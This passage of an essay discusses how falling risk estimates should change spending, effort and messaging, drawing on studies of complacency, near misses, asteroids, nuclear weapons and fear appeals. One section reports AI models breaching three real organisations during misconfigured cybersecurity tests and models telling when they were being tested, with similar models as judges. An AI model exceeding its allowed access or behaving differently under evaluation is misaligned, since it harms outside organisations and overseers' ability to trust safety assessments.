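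Cook chose the model's roughly 40 inputs after thinking about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". The model also largely leaves out research by people the donor doesn't fund, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. This omission matters because there is less reason to hurry if those people are likely to solve the problem.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because other catastrophes might come first. One reader objected to this rate, and it does seem high, since Ord's figures for risks other than AI come to less than 0.1% a year, though the 2% also covers lesser disasters that would make the work useless. The reader also found it odd that spending peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. This is less odd than it sounds, because at that point in the model AGI is still more likely than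 not to lie ahead.

The model leaves out the danger that savings can be lost before they are spent. Cook and Corlouer derived their $4 billion figure from a pool of wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt the following month.

### How long the safety work takes

How urgent a deadline is depends on how long the work takes, which Gan's model estimates. He asks whether, during the 18-month period, a regulator could keep the risk of catastrophe from ever exceeding about 5% a month while ensuring that no stage of AI development arrives more than 12 months late. He sets the 12-month limit because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The model's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

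Without any safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the limit. Each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The shortest possible time is:

ln(danger of final system ÷ limit) ÷ fastest rate of learning = 4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, one plan that works is to spend a year on safety alone and then develop AI at the original pace. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

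Anyone whose risk estimate has fallen can use this formula to adjust her schedule. If the final system were a tenth as dangerous and the limit stayed the same, the minimum time would be 7.4 months. That shortens the necessary work by only a little more than half, so someone who cut her schedule tenfold would finish far too late.

Gan also works out when a pause in development is worthwhile:

value of an extra month = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of waiting

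Early in the period, the current system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come, so a month of research does a lot of good. At the usual level of safety work, by month 15.9 waiting with a dangerous system does more harm than the research prevents.

Ord's argument for waiting still has some force here. A 12-month pause for safety research at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. But if more advanced systems make that research three times as productive, and half of what people learn early goes out of date, the best time to pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Either change alone makes almost no difference. These figures also understate the risk of waiting, because a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the monthly limit.

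The most important assumption is how much a month of research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and he treats that regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause. So his figure of 17.2 months is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

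### What an emergency lets people suspend

These models assume that people can increase their effort at will, but someone who works harder this month may have less energy next year. Anna Salamon wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) for people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI risk. Her first principle is that what they can safely suspend depends on how long the emergency lasts. Skipping meals, sleep, exercise or housework, or running up credit card debt, lets a person do more now but leaves her able to do less later. Staying up all night may make sense if she has five hours to deal with a problem, but if she has a year, she will probably get more done by sleeping normally tonight. The limits also differ by resource, so she might safely neglect the housework for much longer than she could go without sleep.

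Salamon's second principle is that people should make sacrifices only if they know what will help. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. But if nobody knows how to solve a problem, broad skills, friendships and curiosity are more likely to be useful than extra hours on a doubtful plan. In 2022, Salamon thought the most dangerous period for AI could be a couple of years away or more than thirty. Her advice to build general abilities depended more on the lack of good plans than on when that period would come.

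She also distinguished a short-term emergency response from a wake-up call, such as a serious illness that makes someone reconsider how they live. After a wake-up call, people may take better care of their health, settle old conflicts and attempt bolder research, whereas people who are borrowing from the future to meet an emergency neglect their homes and have no energy for anything new.

In the comments on Salamon's post, Buck argued that a high rate of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough to hire only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, and their work may be worth most now if many others will join the field later. Suppose someone could work 60 hours a week for two years before giving up, or 35 hours a week indefinitely. The first plan produces more hours only if the danger comes within about 3.4 years.

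Salamon agreed that long hours could make sense for a single engineering project lasting a year or two. But she didn't expect the danger that soon, and she thought newcomers could become productive enough within two years to offset the growth of the field. In 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then her share of the effort would be negligible, but thirteen years later it still wasn't. Another commenter, Nisan, suggested trying several jobs to find one that a person could do for 60 hours a week.

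Rob Bensinger liked the post but disliked treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate concerns. Parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to prevent a catastrophe. He also thought many people asked too little of themselves and needed the opposite advice. Salamon replied that many people think they *should* believe their safety work helps but don't really expect it to, so sacrificing deep personal goals for that work can go badly. Around 2016 she put off trying to have a child because she expected AI soon, and she later found it hard to care about anything. People who postpone parenthood may also permanently lose the chance to have children.

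Other commenters doubted that free time builds useful abilities. Ben Pace said much of daily life just makes people happy or raises their status, and steven0461 asked why an hour spent repairing motorcycles should help more than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Salamon's argument for flexible skills supports learning to run a project or understand a new science, but it is a weaker defence of hobbies in general.

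Noosphere89 argued that human stress reactions evolved for emergencies lasting days at most and are harmful in emergencies that last years. Valentine thought it was a mistake to treat anything that long as an emergency. Kaj_Sotala pointed out that famines and power struggles must have lasted longer than a few days even in prehistory. On any of these views, fear is a poor guide to how many hours to work on a project that takes years.

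Salamon also warned that claims of emergency spread partly because they make people pass them on before thinking. She recommended treating a demand for urgent action as cautiously as a request for money.

### Getting the deadline wrong

When people treat a long-running risk as a short emergency, they may exhaust themselves and leave just as their experience becomes valuable. Organisations may put up with bad working conditions because fixing them seems less pressing than the next result. They may also choose research that soon goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of research on 2022 language models will still be useful.

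The opposite mistake is to plan as usual when time is short. A donor might keep most of her money invested until it is too late for it to help, or a government might fund a ten-year training programme for a danger five years away.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates what a donor gains by correcting each mistake. If she was almost certain of a medium deadline and learns that it is short, changing her spending plan makes it 40% more effective. If she was almost certain of a short deadline and learns that it is medium, the gain is 20%. These figures rely on the same guesses as the earlier model. They also cover only money, and a donor who overspends can raise more, while a worker who has ruined her health may not recover it.

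Most people are unsure which deadline they face. Suppose a student could start safety work now or spend five years training, after which she would be twice as useful. If the danger comes within those five years, the training is wasted. Counting only her own output, she should train unless the chance of an early danger is above 50%. But Cotton-Barratt's model suggests that her work could matter ten times as much in the early case, because few other people would have had time to contribute. In that case, she should start now if the chance of an early danger is above about 9%.

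## Whether good news about a risk makes people complacent

A lower estimate can be a good reason to work less on a risk, but it can also make people feel so safe that they drop work their own estimates still justify. Complacency means cutting effort or attention by more than the evidence of lower risk warrants, so a fall in effort shows complacency only if it is larger than the evidence justifies.

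### Telling a justified cut from complacency

In Jones's model of spending on AI risk, with his baseline figures, the best budget only halves when the estimated risk falls from 20% to 2%. A government that accepted those figures but cut its budget by 90%, in proportion to the risk, would be complacent. If the estimate fell to 0.2%, the best budget would be zero, so cutting all spending would be correct.

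Nobody knows the right budget for an existential risk that precisely, so it also helps to look at which precautions people cut. Suppose engineers show that a town's dam would survive an earthquake. The town can reasonably cancel its drills for the dam failing in an earthquake. But the engineers learned nothing about leaks, so if the town also stops inspecting the dam for them, it is acting on a general feeling of safety.

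If a donor writes down in advance which finding would lead her to halve her donations, and then halves them when that finding comes, she is probably following the evidence. She would still have a reason to keep funding monitoring that could show she was wrong, because dropping it along with the other work would make a mistake harder to discover.

Most experiments on good news can't use these tests because they have no correct level of effort to compare people's actual effort with. They can show that good news leads people to do less, but sometimes doing less is the right response.

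### Progress as a reason to do something else

People usually have several goals at once, and progress on one can free them to turn to another. *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (Fishbach and Dhar, 2005) tested this in four small studies.

One study involved 45 female students who wanted to lose weight. Each shaded an arrow to show how far she was from her ideal weight. The full arrow represented 5 pounds for some students and 25 pounds for others, so the same distance looked much smaller on the 25-pound arrow. Each student then chose a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift. In the 25-pound group, 85% chose chocolate, compared with 58% in the 5-pound group. The 25-pound group reported being further from their ideal weight, by 11.67 pounds on average compared with 3.92, so feeling close to the goal seems to have mattered more than the distance itself. Similarly, a fall in risk from 20% to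 2% makes the problem look nine-tenths solved, although the remaining danger is still very large.

In another study, 40 students wrote down how long they had studied the day before, on a form where another student had supposedly written an answer and crossed it out. The crossed-out answer was 30 minutes for one group and five hours for the other. Both groups had studied for about three hours. Those who saw "30 minutes" thought they were making more progress (5.20 against 4.20 on a seven-point scale) and were more interested in going out, watching television and having fun (5.0 against 4.31).

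People also relaxed because of progress they only expected to make. Among 52 people at a university gym, those arriving expected their workout to be more effective (7.58 out of 10) than those leaving judged theirs to have been (6.65). Those arriving were also more interested in eating a fatty dinner that evening (3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.88). If officials behave similarly, announcing a large safety programme could lead them to take fewer precautions before the programme has achieved anything.

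But the same action can also strengthen commitment. Fishbach and Dhar asked 50 students to imagine working towards a goal, for example by studying hard all day. Half rated how much progress they would feel they had made, and half rated how committed they would feel. All then rated how likely they would be to do something that conflicted with the goal, such as spending the evening with friends. The average rating was 4.73 out of 7 in the progress group and 3.97 in the commitment group. Students who felt they had made more progress said they were more likely to do the conflicting activity (a correlation of 0.65), while those who felt more committed said they were less likely to (a correlation of −0.37). A researcher who hears that her field has lowered a risk might likewise conclude that the job is nearly done, or that she cares about this work and should continue.

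In the three studies that used rating scales, the main effects are large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. The true effects are probably smaller. An experiment with 50 people in two groups has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and when it does detect one, it usually overestimates its size. This is another form of the optimizer's curse, since readers mostly see the strong results. The outcomes were also a snack, a dinner and an imagined evening, which are very different from a career. And according to later research by Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007), progress frees people to pursue other goals only when the original goal is close. If so, someone whose estimate of the risk falls from 95% to 50% is less likely to relax than someone whose estimate has reached 2%.

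Fishbach and Dhar think that turning to another goal is often reasonable, but becomes a problem when the new activity cancels out the progress, as when people who feel safe become reckless. A donor who moves money from AI to pandemics after her estimate of AI risk falls may be putting it to better use. A company that treated good safety results as permission to take bigger risks could end up no safer than before.

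### Good news about carbon emissions

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested how people respond to real good news about climate change: in 2014, global carbon emissions had stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Some commentators thought that years of gloomy messages had tired the public, and that news of progress might motivate people by showing that their efforts worked.

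A preliminary study of 574 people found that negative emotions were strongly related to motivation to reduce emissions, while hope was only weakly related to it. This doesn't show that distress causes motivation, since people who already care about the climate are more likely to be distressed about it.

In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one left people feeling less at risk and less distressed, and it did less to increase their motivation. It also did not strengthen their sense of efficacy, the belief that an action works and that they can take it. Greater efficacy was the main reason to expect the optimistic message to help.

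The paper's subtitle, which says that a focus on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", goes further than this result. Hornsey and Fielding report a difference between the effects of good news and bad news. Good news could motivate people less than bad news does and still leave them no less motivated than if they had heard nothing.

The experiment also can't show that the readers were wrong to relax a little, but in this case they had little reason to. Emissions stopped rising in 2014, but carbon dioxide was still building up in the atmosphere as fast as it ever had. A reader who understood this should have lowered her estimate of future warming slightly and kept nearly all of her motivation.

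Later experiments have given mixed results. In a set of three, the first with 200 participants, people read a text about climate change that ended either hopefully or bleakly. The bleak ending made the risk seem greater, which fits Hornsey and Fielding's result, and also made people more confident that action would work. The effect was weaker among liberals than among conservatives. In its summary of this research, the British Psychological Society suggests that messages aimed at particular groups might work better than one message for everybody.

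Sustainability Online's *Hope, not fear, can inspire creative problem-solving around sustainability, study suggests* describes a contrary result from research with close to 500 participants. Some watched a hopeful video about climate change and others a frightening one, and the hopeful video did more to help them think creatively about climate problems. But that video was hopeful about possible solutions and didn't tell viewers that the danger was shrinking.

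That difference may explain much of the disagreement. People have less reason to act when they hear that a danger has shrunk, but more when they hear that a solution works. In surveys, people tend to be more politically active if their hope about climate change rests on what others are doing, and less active if it is closer to wishful thinking. Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?* similarly argues for looking beyond hope and helping people solve problems together.

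Researchers have not settled whether good news about a risk makes people complacent. Troy (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describes an active debate between researchers who fear that threatening messages make people feel helpless and others who fear that reassuring ones make them complacent. Most of the evidence comes from people's reactions to a single message. Chapman (2017) cites the journalist David Roberts's complaint that researchers know little or nothing about how such emotional responses develop over time. These long-term responses matter most for someone who has worked on a risk for ten years.

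### Near misses that look like successes

Sometimes the good news is only that a disaster didn't happen. A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck didn't, such as when a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment or a bomb fails to go off.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both clearly higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

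Dillon and Tinsley favour the explanation that near misses change how dangerous a situation feels without necessarily changing the probability people would give if asked. If they are right, someone could keep quoting the same p(doom) while behaving as if it had fallen.

How a near miss should change a risk estimate depends on why the disaster didn't happen. Suppose an engineer thinks the safeguards at a plant are equally likely to be good or poor. With good safeguards, the plant has a 1% chance of disaster and a 2% chance of a near miss each year. With poor ones, the chances are 10% and 20%. Her estimate of the risk of disaster is therefore 5.5% a year. After a year with no incident, good safeguards become somewhat more likely, and her estimate should fall to about 4.8%. After a near miss, poor safeguards become ten times as likely as good ones, and her estimate should rise to about 9.2%.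 Someone who counts the near miss as another safe year would lower their estimate when they should raise it. The effect would be different if a safeguard had stopped the accident as its designers intended, since that is evidence that the safeguard works.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin tested both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people in both groups who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less flood insurance than others, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate when another hurricane threatened.

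A near miss can also make people more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using the cases of a house, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig, each threatened by a storm. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss "resilient" if it seems to show that people or buildings can cope, and "vulnerable" if it shows how close they came to harm. People who see a near miss as resilient are less likely to take precautions against the next hazard.

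Visible damage encourages people to interpret a near miss more cautiously. In a later experiment on hurricanes, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people took fewer precautions after hearing of a harmless near miss than after hearing of one that did obvious harm or hearing of no near miss. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk.

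*Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. That is too strong, because the evidence from the field is weaker than the evidence from experiments. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

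Researchers interviewed 871 Florida residents as Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019 and surveyed 255 of them again months after it missed. Average worry about flooding fell only from 2.6 to 2.4. Their estimates of the probability of a flood didn't change significantly, which fits Dillon and Tinsley's view that near misses affect feelings more than stated probabilities.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed with 298 respondents. Scores on it predict how people respond to a near miss in an invented disaster.

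Organisations may be able to influence how complacent people become. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Peter Madsen's finding that NASA recognised near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Madsen advises leaders to back up their words with action, because employees notice what managers actually value.

### Asteroids after the survey

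Asteroids are the clearest case in which an estimate of an existential risk fell for good reasons. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding, within ten years, at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre. Astronomers reached that target a few years late. They photograph the same parts of the sky repeatedly, look for points of light that move, and calculate where each object will go over the next century.

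Astronomers lowered the estimated risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth about twentyfold by finding the asteroids, without moving any. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in an average century as 1 in 6,000. By the time he wrote it, astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit. Only the undiscovered 5% were still a danger, so the chance for the next century was 5% of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000.

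Astronomers kept working on the risk after the good news. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. An asteroid of that size couldn't cause human extinction, but it could devastate a region. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) reports that the yearly budget for this work rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. By 2019 it was about $150 million, much of it for the DART spacecraft, which deliberately struck a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

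Shifting away from large asteroids made sense, because finding the last few would remove very little risk. The larger budget is harder to justify by existential risk alone. Ord puts the existential risk from all asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century, or 80 expected deaths a year at today's population. At $10 million per life, removing all of that risk would be worth up to $800 million a year, but a search for 140-metre asteroids removes almost none of it. The case for the search depends on the cities and regions it might save.

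NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin, having found fewer than half of the 140-metre asteroids. In 2022 it proposed a two-year delay to a space telescope designed to find the rest, so that it could fund other missions. The good news could not justify this delay, because nothing had reduced the danger from the asteroids not yet found. Budget pressure explains the decision better than complacency does, but the effect on the search was the same.

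A risk estimate can rise and then fall sharply without anyone having made a mistake, as happened with asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and soon saw that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance at 3.1%, and six days later at 0.004%.

At first, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space on that date, and that the Earth lay inside the strip. If the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, the chance of a collision is roughly 1%. New observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 33 times the width of the Earth and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. So when an asteroid is going to miss, the estimated chance of a collision usually rises before it collapses.

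Astronomers were right to stop treating 2024 YR4 as a threat to the Earth. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to wreck a city though not to endanger humanity. But concluding that the search for asteroids had become less important would have been complacent. Telescopes found 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach to the Earth, and it was too small to count towards the 140-metre target. In Dillon's terms, it was both a resilient near miss, because astronomers worked out its path nearly eight years before the possible impact, and a vulnerable one, because they noticed it so late. Both readings support keeping the warning system and improving it.

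### Nuclear weapons after the Cold War

The danger from nuclear weapons also seemed to fall, but nobody could calculate by how much. In 1984 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger, at three minutes to midnight. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, it moved the clock back to 17 minutes. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now.

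Some of the fall in risk was real, because the United States and the Soviet Union no longer expected to fight over Europe and had signed treaties to reduce their arsenals. But a sixfold cut in warheads didn't necessarily reduce the chance of catastrophe by as much, because the remaining weapons could still destroy both countries many times over.

The Cold War's end didn't prevent accidents. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's advisers activated the briefcase he could use to order a nuclear attack, and only then established that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar operators.

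Public attention probably fell much further than the danger did. In June 1982, about a million people marched in New York against the nuclear arms race, but no movement of that size survived the 1990s. Governments responded more sensibly in at least one respect. From 1991, the United States paid to dismantle or secure weapons in the former Soviet republics, which shifted effort from the shrinking danger of nuclear war to the growing danger that weapons would be stolen or misused.

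Philanthropy followed a less simple pattern. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation both started large programmes on nuclear war in the 1980s. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, another important funder, broke up in 2001. MacArthur, which had supplied about 45% of the field's money, made its last grants in 2023.

MacArthur probably didn't withdraw out of complacency, though it looks that way. It withdrew after outside evaluators thought the programme was unlikely to reach its ambitious main goal, which concerned the materials used to make nuclear weapons. A foundation can judge that progress on a problem is unlikely while believing the danger is as great as ever.

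But the reduction wasn't warranted for the field as a whole. Ord thought the risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and because the New START arms treaty was due to expire in February 2026. If the returns to a year's funding are roughly logarithmic, a 45% cut also makes the next dollar about 1.8 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.55).

In the 1990s, it was reasonable to spend less on preventing a deliberate war between the superpowers, but not to assume that the risk of accidents had also disappeared or that the risk of deliberate war would stay low.

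### Anthropic's risk ratings in 2026

An AI company may publish a reassuring assessment while its systems are rapidly becoming more capable. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the dangers it found. Its ratings include alignment risk, the risk from a model acting in ways its makers did not intend.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It called this risk "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover disasters in which people deliberately used the model to cause harm, so its low rating was not a low estimate of p(doom).

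A reader who remembered only that Anthropic rated the risk "very low" would have missed that the assessed risk had risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, again rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the same rating to Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the card's qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

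On 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

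The reassuring rating published in July can't have caused a mistake made in April. Anthropic had also called the risk very low in February, but that doesn't show that the earlier rating made its staff complacent when they set up the tests, since people misconfigure software for many reasons. The dates also don't show that the breaches caused the higher rating in September.

The breaches are evidence about the safeguards. As in the example of the plant, an incident that got past a barrier should usually raise the estimated risk, even if the damage was limited. But the breaches don't prove that the "very low" rating was wrong, because it concerned contributions to a catastrophe, and a model could break into three organisations without coming close to causing one.

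Outside readers had already questioned how much confidence the ratings deserved. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post about a slightly earlier model, argues that some of the card's reassurance went beyond its evidence. The tests may not have measured what they were meant to, the model could sometimes tell it was being tested, and the AI systems judging its behaviour were very similar to it. The post doesn't claim that the model was unsafe. It also notes that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more advanced than Mythos Preview.

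In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi thinks that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is slowly rising. On this view, each month without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety, and people who treat it as strong evidence make the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley found at NASA. The argument about near misses is sound, but it doesn't show how fast the risk is rising.

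Publishing bad news is some evidence that a company is not complacent. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), the same critic was moderately reassured by Anthropic's August report because it revealed alarming details that the company had no obligation to disclose. Openness helps outsiders find mistakes, but a company can be open about its failures and still be slow to fix them.

Evidence that the ratings had made Anthropic complacent would have to come from records of what its staff did, such as engineers checking the boundaries of a test environment less often after a favourable assessment, or a manager citing the rating when refusing to pay for a safeguard. If the checks had stayed the same and one had failed, the company would need better checks, and a more pessimistic rating alone would not have prevented the breaches.

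## Choosing between fear, hope and plain numbers when telling others

A person whose estimate of existential risk has fallen from 20% to 2% still has to describe the danger to donors, officials, journalists or friends. She can describe how everyone might die, talk about solutions that seem promising, or give the number and her reasons for it. Her choice affects whether people act and whether their beliefs about the risk are accurate.

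### How fear might lead to action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into protecting themselves, such as a photograph of a smoker's lungs. It can also put people off. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Janis and Feshbach described people who stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker or played down the danger.

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation of why people react differently to frightening messages. According to her extended parallel process model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it. Their answer depends on response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that they can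 take it.

When threat and efficacy both seem high, people try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. If the threat seems high but they see little they can do about it, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. A smoker who thinks she can quit may throw away her cigarettes after seeing the photograph, while one who has failed five times may decide that doctors exaggerate. On this account, someone who hears that AI might kill everyone and that she can't do anything about it is likely to change the subject.

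### What the experiments on fear found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which puts the average person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group.

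The results support only part of Witte's model. Messages worked better if they told people they could take the recommended action or that it would help, but messages without such a statement did not backfire. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones in the experiments that compared them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals made people less likely to follow the advice.

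*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people to find out which type of efficacy matters. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations when the message included a claim that the action works (response efficacy) and 0.18 when it didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action (self-efficacy) made almost no difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without it). Witte's model implies that a message needs both. But only one study had varied self-efficacy on its own, so the evidence that response efficacy helps is much better than the evidence that self-efficacy doesn't.

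Some researchers still think fear appeals work only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. One reason for caution is that changing what people say is easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw a version without the fear appeal.

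These findings probably apply only weakly to extinction. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social problems, the closest category to existential risk. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, and doctors can show that it works, whereas people can't protect only themselves from extinction or point to one that a donation or a protest prevented.

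People also doubt that they personally can help. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how much different groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a seven-point scale, governments averaged 5.78 and typical citizens 3.04. A speaker who uses fear would therefore do better to ask citizens to press their government for a specific measure than to ask them to save the world. It may also help to ask for a one-time action, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had more effect on one-time actions than on repeated ones.

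### Sharing a warning and working on the problem

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was meant to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a literary text. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight per person.

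The negative-emotion approach increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it also seemed to reduce tree planting, which none of the 11 approaches increased. The effects on opinions were small. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%.

Fear may not have caused the drop in tree planting. The four approaches that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five approaches increased tree planting, but inducing negative emotions was not one of them. The adjustment was exploratory, and a task that takes time is a poor guide to whether people would give money. Still, a campaign that measured its success by social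 media shares could conclude that fear worked best while getting no extra help with the problem.

Plain numbers can also fail to change what people do. Environmental agencies often encourage people to calculate their carbon footprints, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found in a set of experiments that this feedback did not motivate people to change their behaviour.

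Hope about a solution may motivate people more than news that the danger is shrinking, perhaps because such hope is close to the belief that a recommended action will work (response efficacy), which made frightening messages more effective. The person with the 2% estimate can therefore combine a serious warning with hope, as long as she has evidence that the action she recommends helps.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

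Some critics object to any talk of extinction from AI because it may distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called such talk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the consistent style of the *New York Times*.

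In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

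The title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but a large distraction effect on individual readers looks unlikely. The experiments can't show what happens in institutions. A reader can rate every danger highly, but a legislature that spends a week on extinction has one less week for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide well-documented harms.

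Critics also argue that warnings about extinction make AI seem more powerful and so attract investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's release attracted investors and then worried people because the technology was advancing faster. That seems at least as plausible, but neither side can settle the question by noting that warnings and investment grew at the same time.

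Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested how people judge AI's risks, so their study provides little evidence about whether people would donate, protest or vote differently. A speaker who wants one of those results would have to test whether her message produces it.

### Why 20% and 2% can feel the same

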